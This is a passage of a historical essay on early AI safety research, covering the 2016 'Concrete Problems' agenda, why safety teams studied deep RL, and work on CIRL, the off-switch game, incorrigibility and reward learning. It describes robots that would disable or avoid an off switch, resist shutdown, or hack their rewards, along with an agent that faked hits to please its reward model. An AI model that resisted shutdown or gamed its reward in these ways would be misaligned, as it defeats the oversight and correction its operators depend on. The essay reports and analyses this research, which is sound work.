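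The method fails if the training data included no noisy recordings. It also assumes that a given input has the same correct answer in both settings, which nobody can check without labels from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues considered making weaker statistical assumptions, training on many kinds of data, and having the system ask people for help when it detects that it can't make reliable predictions. The main experiment they proposed was to train a speech recognizer whose confidence would stay accurate on noisy or accented speech, even if its transcriptions got worse.

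### How far the agenda relied on reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues argued that accidents were becoming a more pressing concern because RL was becoming more promising, agents and their environments more complex, and AI systems more autonomous. They thought safety problems could exist without any of these trends, but that each trend could make them worse. They argued that a speech system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while a system that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone corrects it. They discussed RL agents and supervised learning "for concreteness" and expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. Even so, they built the main experiments for four of the five problems around agents.

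Of the problems on the 2016 agenda, safe exploration most clearly requires an agent, because a network that learns from a fixed collection of text or photographs never tries an action to see what happens. Side effects also require a system that changes its surroundings, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photograph does no damage unless a person or machine acts on the label.

Only some forms of reward hacking require an agent. A system must be able to act to tamper with its own sensors, but Goodhart's law applies to anything that people optimize hard against an imperfect measure. The advertising example does not require an agent with long-term plans. A plain text predictor cannot change the text that determines its score, but it can learn to please users with false answers if someone later trains it on their approval.

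Scalable oversight and distributional shift apply equally to classifiers and text predictors. Checking a summary of a long book takes a person a lot of time, as does checking an office that a robot has cleaned. Amodei and colleagues borrowed one remedy from language processing, in which a user, instead of labeling each sentence, tells the system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. Their examples of distributional shift included wrong medical diagnoses and a language model that produces offensive text while rating it as harmless with high confidence.

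The oversight problem is therefore the best evidence in the agenda that its authors preferred RL even where another kind of network would have worked. Their stated reasons concerned technical progress, and they did not argue that future AI would be a utility maximizer. But wireheading, the delusion box and low-impact agents all came from writers who had reasoned about ideal agents. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* places that style of reasoning in the 2000s and relates it to a wider trend in AI research of modeling systems as rational agents. The older theory probably influenced which problems made the list, whatever made RL attractive for studying them.

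### Announcements and first experiments

Google and OpenAI both promoted the agenda. Olah (2016) complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. He called the five problems minor at present but important for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) addressed machine learning researchers who wondered how much safety work anyone could do yet. It explained four of the problems with RL agents and the fifth, distributional shift, with image classifiers.

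In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a review for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) explained why the focus on RL made sense to safety researchers. She called RL "currently the most promising framework for building artificial agents" and concluded that safety guidelines for it were especially important. Her claim was only about agents, but anyone who expected advanced AI to be an agent would easily have concluded that RL was the most promising method overall.

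Funding was also available for this work. In a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the agenda on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, as a guide to the research it would be most excited to fund. The recommendation was not independent, since he disclosed that four of the agenda's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organization.

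Small-scale experiments began almost immediately. OpenAI reported that people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, its collection of RL environments. MIRI announced that participants in its summer colloquium had made safety environments for Gym, and it asked for volunteers to create more and run experiments on them. By January 2017 Amodei had moved to OpenAI. His *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (2017) presented reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift in Universe, OpenAI's platform for training agents on games and other software. DeepMind's gridworlds followed later that year.

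The agenda continued to serve as an introduction to the field. Two years later, Sodhani (2018) still considered it one of the most important pieces on the subject in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It is harder to tell how much research the agenda caused. The talk *AGI Safety* dates a broad shift to 2016, when theoretical problems started to become concrete and leading developers began to form safety teams. But the companies were already hiring safety researchers when the agenda appeared, and Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption had come out shortly before.

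### Missing topics and later revisions

Krakovna already suspected that the list was incomplete. It omits deliberate misuse because Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents. They acknowledged misuse, privacy, fairness and security as related problems that deserved urgent research, but a reader who took the five problems for the whole of AI safety would still have missed a great deal.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives deception only passing attention. It notes that a capable agent might see through a trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere, but it does not make this a research problem. It says even less about learned goals. Its third source of accidents covers systems that would behave correctly if they had perfect beliefs, which leaves out an agent that has accurate beliefs and the right reward during training but still learns to pursue something else. The paper comes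 closest to this problem in a footnote about RL systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others, where it notes that the sub-agents might not serve the goals of the agent above them.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, objected that AI safety research focuses too often on what a developer controls, such as the reward function and training, while many real failures come from how users, companies and others interact with a system. They examined real failures under three of the five headings. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator looked at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much.

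Raji and Dobbe classified both crashes as safe exploration problems, but the fit is loose because neither car was trying an action to learn its effect. Distributional shift better describes the technical side, since one car failed to identify a pedestrian and the other failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. Their main point still holds, because a working override does not help if nobody is ready to use it. Amodei and colleagues had said that their methods would not replace testing or careful design, but they said little about how companies behave. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues later published an agenda for this approach, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025), with Krakovna among the contributors.

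*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was the most direct revision of the 2016 agenda. Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both. The new agenda kept reward hacking, side effects and robustness to unfamiliar situations, and added detecting malicious use, finding hidden functions that an attacker plants during training, and using machine learning for cyberdefense. It also covered deception, which a system might learn because deceiving people wins their approval, and the risk that a system may pursue a different objective from the one written for it. Large language models raised new concerns. GPT-3, for example, had learned some arithmetic without being explicitly trained to do it, so developers could no longer assume that they knew what a model could do.

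Dan Hendrycks explained the wider scope in Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021). He wanted thousands of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and most of them worked on text or images and never used the Bellman equation. He still expected that an existential catastrophe would probably require a competent agent making a sequence of decisions. But he thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds and simulated robots, and that much useful safety work did not need RL. He and his coauthors had taken about a year after GPT-3 to reorient themselves, and he thought a list written in autumn 2020 would have been far more confused.

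## Why safety teams chose deep reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2017

Safety researchers had three plausible reasons to experiment on deep RL agents. The agents resembled the utility maximizers of earlier theory. RL looked like the most likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. And RL experiments suited very small teams.

Each reason would have led to different behavior. If people chose RL because of the theory, those trained in it should have started first, and they had reason to start before DeepMind's Atari results. If they chose it because of a forecast, they should have started after those results and cited them. If they chose it for convenience, they should have preferred whatever took the least compute and effort to run, whether or not it resembled an agent.

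### From AIXI to DeepMind

The best evidence for the theory is who did the work. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, supervised the doctorates of Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Leike, Everitt and Legg wrote "AI Safety Gridworlds" with five others, including Laurent Orseau, who had been writing about ideal agents since at least 2011. Legg and Leike also worked with four other researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on people's judgments of their behavior.

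In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike said he became interested in AGI around 2012, when it was unclear how anyone would build it. He chose to study AIXI because he wanted results that would hold however AGI was built. His thesis showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behavior depends on the universal computer used to measure program length. He still found it a helpful picture of an advanced agent, because it plans ahead much as AlphaGo searches through possible moves.

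Leike had spent years proving theorems about reinforcement learning, and he turned to experiments only after DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari and then AlphaGo convinced him that deep RL "was going somewhere". His mathematics was little use to him afterwards. The proofs that RL algorithms find good policies mostly cover agents that store their values in a table. When a function estimates the values instead, learning can fail even in a problem with two states.

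The theory may still have affected how he and others read the results. Someone who already pictured AGI as an agent that maximizes reward could see the Atari player as a crude first version of it. But people without that training also focused on agents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, none of whom had studied under Hutter, and most of the main experiments it proposed involved agents.

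### The argument from generality

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside recalled in 2022 that people had encouraged safety researchers in other parts of deep learning to use RL environments, on the grounds that RL is "strictly more general". As mathematics, this is right. To turn image classification into RL, let the observation be a photograph $x$ and the action a label $a$. The reward is 1 if $a$ is the correct label $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends after one step. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

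$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a=y]\right] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is the average probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. Predicting the next word fits the same mold, with words as the actions. The translation does not work in reverse, because a fixed list of photographs and labels cannot represent an action that changes what the agent sees next.

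Recasting a supervised learning problem as RL discards information. When a supervised network picks the wrong label out of 1,000, the training data supply the right one. An RL agent learns only that its guess was wrong, and if it guesses at random, it needs 1,000 tries on average to find the right label. Hendrycks and Woodside objected that researchers need not treat a problem as RL just because they can, and that the problems RL adds were much harder to make progress on.

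The motive behind the generality argument is unclear. It could come directly from AIXI, which treats every task as collecting reward in an unknown environment. Leike, however, based his version on the products he expected people to want, which were systems that can do what a person does with a mouse and keyboard. That involves a sequence of decisions, such as which link to click or which character to type in an email, so he considered it an RL problem, though one without an obvious reward function.

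### Whether deep RL shaped the theory

In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher in computational cognitive science, gave a talk on the philosophy behind AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Tan described five tendencies in the field and thought that recent successes in deep RL had strongly influenced three of them. Before those successes, much AI research had relied on logic, planning and models of cognition. In the discussion afterward, Tan added that describing all human motivation as reward obscures its structure, such as the reasons people can give for what they do.

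Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that the credit belonged to deep learning in general. Tan agreed and corrected the text, so the argument does less to explain the choice of RL in particular. Shah also asked why the influence was bad. He argued that researchers with little other evidence about how AI will develop have good reason to study the most successful method, especially when there are so few researchers.

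Hutter, Omohundro and Bostrom had all described utility maximizers before the Atari work, so the idea cannot have come from deep RL. Tan also did not attribute to deep RL the field's habit of judging value by outcomes, which is the habit closest to that older theory. Tan's account is more convincing for people who joined the field later. Tan noted that career advisers at the non-profit 80,000 Hours were telling newcomers to learn deep learning and deep RL. They would have learned the vocabulary of reward during their first programming exercises, so it would have seemed natural to them whatever they thought of expected utility.

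### The expected route to general AI

Researchers at the time spoke more often about where AI was heading. In an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that OpenAI concentrated on RL and on learning across many environments "instead of just focusing on supervised machine learning". He thought this focus was very similar to DeepMind's and probably set the two apart from other institutions. A year earlier, Krakovna had called RL the most promising framework for building agents. Leike made a similar point in a March 2018 interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), where he described deep RL as being about general-purpose agents that interact with their environment.

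Amodei's views offer little support for the theory. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought that AGI would destroy humanity by default, though he thought it could. He preferred to ask what could go wrong with a system regardless of how powerful it was, and he expected the same kind of failure in an AGI as in a simple agent playing a video game. If he was right, researchers could reasonably study that failure in a game without assuming that an AGI would maximize expected utility.

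Later accounts make the forecast that AGI would come from deep RL sound more widely shared than it was. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a retrospective in the AI news outlet Transformer, calls RL the dominant paradigm of 2019, but Amodei remarked that a focus on RL distinguished two laboratories from the rest. RL was dominant in the places where people said they were trying to build AGI, which were also the places hiring safety researchers. Leike recalled in 2023 that AGI had seemed likely to come from training deep RL agents on something like OpenAI's Universe platform. Such agents might have become very capable without understanding language or what people care about.

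The forecast also reflected the cost of labeling data. As one participant in the online discussion of Hendrycks and Woodside's essay remembered the reasoning, supervised learning needed people to label enormous amounts of data, whereas an RL agent could learn from cheap simulations and keep improving in the real world. Progress in Go seemed to support this. The first AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, while AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself.

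However, reward is easy to provide only when a program can calculate it, and nobody knew how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues designed their method to avoid having a person score the agent's behavior directly, which they called "prohibitively expensive" because deep RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Watching 1,000 hours would take a person 25 weeks at 40 hours a week.

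The argument about labels also applied at least as well to language models, which don't need labels. People who made it were comparing RL with supervised learning and seem to have thought little about self-supervised learning.

Not everyone who acted on the forecast was confident in it. In 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knew whether deep RL would scale up to AGI, but he thought safety researchers should take the possibility seriously and plan for it. On this view, a researcher could sensibly work on RL without believing it would probably scale that far.

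### Environments, code and cost

By 2016 a safety researcher could begin an RL experiment with very little preparation. That April, OpenAI released Gym, which gave many environments a common interface, so the same code could train an agent on a pole-balancing task or an Atari game. Through Gym, Christiano and colleagues used both the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard suite of Atari games, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. They trained agents with two existing RL algorithms, using settings that already worked and changing only one setting in one of the algorithms. Leike and colleagues also tested two existing agents, A2C and Rainbow, and wrote their gridworlds with an open-source game engine.

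Gridworlds were also extremely cheap. None was larger than ten cells by ten, and the agents' networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, so 100,000 weights is a generous estimate. Each agent trained for a million steps, and Rainbow learned from 64 stored transitions at every second step, or 32 million examples in all. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per example:

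$$6 \times 10^{5} \times (3.2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2 \times 10^{13}$$

GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights in its largest version and about 40 gigabytes of training text, or very roughly 10 billion word fragments. A single pass through that text takes

$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{10} \approx 9 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, over four million times as many as the gridworld run. Eight environments, two agents and 20 random starting points make 320 gridworld runs, and all of them together would still need less than a ten-thousandth of the computing for GPT-2. Atari agents cost more than this, since they had to process images, but they were within reach of a small team. In 2016 DeepMind published A3C, the method from which A2C derives, and showed that it could learn Atari games on a single multi-core processor without a graphics card.

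Safety researchers chose RL partly because its environments had a true reward against which they could check what an agent had learned. Christiano and colleagues could hide a game's score from the agent, train it on human judgments instead, and then use the score to measure how well it had learned. They could also replace the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score, to find out how much human error mattered. Small text models were also inexpensive to train, and code that Karpathy released in 2015 let anyone with one graphics processor train a network to write text character by character. But a chatbot of the time had no comparable number for how good its answers were.

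Failures were easy to see, too. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence task description and showed them pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. The contractors typically answered within five seconds. In the Atari game Hero, where a player earns points by shooting spiders, one agent learned to stand close to a spider, begin to fire and then turn away. Its learned reward model credited it with a hit each time, but anyone watching could see that the spider was still alive.

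Deep RL was nevertheless hard to work with. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that training the same agent from ten random starting points could produce very different results. In the gridworld experiments, he and his colleagues discarded the worst 5 of every 20 runs. Amodei had hoped to use OpenAI's Universe to train an agent on one of a hundred racing games and see how it misbehaved in another. But Universe connected to games through a browser, and the many copies of the learning program fell out of step, which made training difficult. By July 2017 OpenAI was de-emphasizing Universe and working on a synchronous replacement.

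If OpenAI's researchers had only wanted an easy subject, they could have switched to image classifiers at that point. They rebuilt their tools instead, which suggests that they had another reason to study agents. Convenience had a clearer influence on which problems safety researchers studied. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight, reward learning and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. They explained that these problems were harder to set up as gridworlds and that they did not consider them unimportant.

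### Working inside RL laboratories

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found RL more convenient to study than other subjects, because their small teams depended on colleagues' code and advice, and those colleagues mostly worked on RL. In mid-2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start. DeepMind's technical safety team was so small when Leike applied that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

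But these researchers had chosen their employers. Amodei told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI partly because it was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. Leike wanted to be part of the project that eventually builds AGI because he doubted that anyone could add safety at a late stage. If people joined RL laboratories because they expected those laboratories to build AGI, then that expectation also explains why RL was convenient for them to study.

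Amodei's earlier career helps to separate the two. He had helped lead a supervised learning project on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. He co-wrote the 2016 agenda while at Google Brain, where Jozefowicz and colleagues had just set their record in language modeling. Neither his expertise nor his employer gave him a special reason to prefer RL, yet the agenda focused heavily on agents. However, his coauthor Schulman was an RL specialist at OpenAI, and Amodei moved there about a month after the agenda came out, so he may already have shared its outlook.

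### How far the explanations can be told apart

Krakovna in 2016 and Amodei in 2017 described what they believed at the time, and both support the forecast. But Hendrycks and Woodside, Leike in 2023 and Transformer were looking back after language models had overtaken game-playing agents, when it was natural to remember a mistaken forecast.

Leike's two earlier interviews differ in emphasis. When Wiblin and Harris asked him in 2018 why he had given up theory for experiments, he said that experimental work was under-explored and seemed easier, and did not mention the Atari paper or AlphaGo. In 2019 he made both central to his explanation. The accounts are compatible, because ease explains why he stopped proving theorems, and the Atari and AlphaGo results explain why he chose deep RL. The 2018 account, which is closest to the event, gives more weight to ease.

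On balance, the forecast is the best-supported reason safety teams preferred RL to other kinds of neural network. The theory probably made a few influential people more willing to believe the forecast, and they chose their experiments largely for convenience. Nobody can say exactly how much each reason mattered, because the same few people often had all three.

MIRI's work is partial evidence that the theory of ideal agents was not enough on its own to make researchers focus on deep RL. MIRI's researchers were the most committed to reasoning about ideal agents, but they did not work at an RL laboratory. When some of them turned to machine learning in 2016, several of their topics concerned classifiers or systems that imitate people, and agents took up a smaller share of their agenda than of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

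## Learning rewards from people, 2016 to 2018

The agendas of 2016 described what goes wrong when a reward function is mistaken, but did not settle how to get a correct one. Two groups tried to have machines learn reward functions from people. Researchers at CHAI, Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley, modeled the problem as a game between a person and a robot and studied it with proofs and small simulations. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained deep networks on people's judgments of an agent's behavior.

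### A game with a hidden reward

Ordinary RL looks for behavior that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse RL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. If a woman walks around a lawn every morning instead of across it, a robot could infer that her reward function penalizes stepping on the grass. Behavior rarely identifies a single reward function, because many functions fit the same behavior, and one that gives zero to everything fits any behavior.

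In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using inverse RL to give robots human goals. First, a robot that copied a person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Designers can fix this by giving the robot one permanent goal, which is to maximize the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse RL assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, and working efficiently is a poor way to teach. For example, someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee does not show the robot where the spare coffee is.

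Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both see the state $s_t$ and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. Together they try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The robot begins with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human act. Because the robot's reward depends on $\theta$, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, without anyone having to program learning or teaching as a separate goal.

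Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with office supplies. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so an efficient worker makes two staples. But a robot that expects efficient work will then conclude that she prefers staples, without knowing by how much, and will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that she hardly cares which it makes, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

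The best strategies in such a game are hard to compute, though less hard than in most games where players have private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players need to consider only the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$, not the whole history of play. They proved this for players who can agree on their strategies beforehand, which they admitted was infeasible with real people. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, added that people might find it easier just to do the task well than to teach optimally, which would require them to think about how the robot learns too.

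The experiment did not answer that objection, because no people took part. A program played the human and steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot then acted alone from a random position. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the robot's location. In one condition the program headed straight for the best spot and stayed there. In the other it chose a path that would tell the robot more about the reward, for example by visiting two good spots. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive paths gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and led it to act better afterwards. Neither player used a neural network. The result supports the claim that demonstrations chosen to teach work better than efficient ones when the teacher knows exactly how the learner works. Few users of a household robot would know this about their robot.

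### The off-switch game

Omohundro had argued that a robot with almost any goal would resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked whether a robot would still resist if it was unsure of its goal and knew that the person at the switch had better information.

The robot has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the person, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or presses the switch. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

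$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Suppose a cleaning robot is about to throw out a stack of papers. It estimates a 70 percent chance that they are trash and a 30 percent chance that they are notes the owner needs. Throwing out trash is worth 10 to her, and throwing out her notes loses her 20, so acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, she stops it whenever the papers are notes, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The incentive to wait is the difference, 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7 - 13e$, which is better than acting as long as she errs less than about 46 percent of the time.

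Now suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the papers are trash. Acting immediately is worth 9.7, and waiting for an owner who never errs is worth 9.9. If she errs with probability $e$, waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so the robot defers only if $e$ is less than about 2 percent. If she errs 5 percent of the time, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might choose wrongly. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive is

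$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the off switch were triggered at random.

Orseau and Armstrong's agents learn as if nobody will interrupt them again. The robot in the off-switch game instead expects that someone may switch it off, and it leaves the switch working because a press would give it information about what the person wants. By the same reasoning, the robot should sometimes refuse to be switched off, because some presses carry little information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child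 a big red off switch.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an unsure robot is also less useful. In simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The model covers a single decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. They assumed the robot's beliefs instead of training a robot to form them, and they represented the human with a formula that makes errors rarer as the stakes rise. With one setting, the human wrongly approves an action with a value of −20 to her about 2 percent of the time, but one with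 a value of −1 about 45 percent of the time. Real people make large mistakes about important matters, especially if a machine misleads them.

Later work mostly revised this model of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the mathematics to people who are not always rational, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworked it to allow for limited reasoning and outcomes that a person cannot rank against each other.

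### When the robot's model is wrong

The proof that a robot will defer assumes that the robot considers the right set of possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used small games to show what happens when it does not. In each game, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it calculates the value of the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$.

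The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other game, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from obeying.

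If the designers wire the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and press the button when the robot disobeys, which gives her an average of 0.9. But the robot also chooses where to go, and the faulty robot avoids the place where the button works if it can. Carey tried Armstrong's idea of compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the button slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when avoiding it brought a small gain, such as spare parts from the dismantled button.

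A few months earlier, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had presented the other side in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They proved that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences does better on average than one that follows every order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described the disagreement as a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug.

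Milli and colleagues ran simulations to find out which errors in the robot's model matter. If the robot tracked features that the human did not care about, it became more obedient than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. If it lacked features that she did care about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse. They therefore proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates whether it would have followed each one if it had received no other orders. A robot with a good model should nearly always have followed them. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it treats its model as missing something and obeys from then on. In simulation, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results when no features were missing.

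Carey answered that the test relies on the rest of the robot working properly. He described a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. When the human orders the good one, the robot records a correct prediction every time, passes the trial, and then always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down. He wanted a small module that engineers could verify separately and that the robot would have no incentive to remove. It would stop the robot even if its reward function, beliefs and list of actions were all wrong. He thought such a system was feasible but didn't design one.

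Carey is right that a shutdown button should not depend on the software it is meant to override. His games don't show how common such errors would be, since he chose the 10 percent error rate and the loss of 50. The two sides were closer in practice than the debate suggests, because Milli and colleagues recommended that designers err on the side of obedience until their models improve. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that a CIRL robot handles shutdown correctly under four demanding conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed.

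### The reward function as evidence

A sign error in the code is an extreme case. More often, a designer writes a reward function that works in every situation she thought of but fails in one she didn't. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

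In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. Her reward function has no term for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through. But the function carries no information about lava, because her test maps had none and she would have seen the same behavior whether it gave lava a penalty of 1,000, a bonus or nothing.

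To express this mathematically, let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote down for each kind of terrain, $w$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The robot assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^\top \phi(\xi)\big]\right)$$

where $\xi$ is a path the robot would take in training under the written weights, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the terrain along it, and $\beta$ reflects how good Alice is at writing reward functions. In other words, she is more likely to write weights that produce behavior she likes on the maps she tested. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over $w$. It pins down the trade-off between dirt and grass, and leaves the weight on lava about as uncertain as it was before.

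The robot also has to act cautiously on that uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut over one lava cell saves 2 points, and the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst weight among a sample of plausible ones. In this example the worst weight is −10, so the robot would go around the lava.

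"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Lava appeared only on the test maps, where it covered 5 percent of the area. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. This imitated reward hacking, because a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava to collect its reward. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally, and in the two-sensor version it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

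A harder version removed the lava indicator and gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference because it reasoned from behavior planned using the classifier's labels. It had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched this behavior and work out how uncertain that sum was.

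None of these robots was a deep RL agent. They planned routes on small maps using simple weighted sums as reward functions, and the method had to solve a planning problem repeatedly during inference. The experimenters picked the written weights themselves, in some tests at random, instead of having real designers write them, so they did not find out what mistakes people make. Their model also treats mistakes as independent, although a designer who forgets to account for lava once will probably forget it every time. And a robot that avoids whatever it has never seen will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea by having the robot ask its designer to choose between possible reward functions.

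The Berkeley work is evidence about why safety researchers studied RL. It drew more on the theory of utility maximizers than any other experimental work of the period, since it modeled both human and robot as maximizing expected utility, but it hardly needed deep learning. Researchers could study ideal agents with a grid world and some algebra. The deep networks came from laboratories that were already training them to play Atari games.

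### Learning from comparisons

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues published their experiments on training agents from people's judgments. They called their method a specific instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. They asked whether a deep network could be trained with a practical amount of human feedback, and did not try to compute an optimal strategy for the human or the agent.

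Besides the policy network, they trained a second kind of network, the reward model, which took in what the agent saw and did and output a number $\hat{r}$ in place of the hidden reward. Training consisted of three processes that ran at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behavior and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one, calls it a tie or says she can't tell.
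3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's choices.

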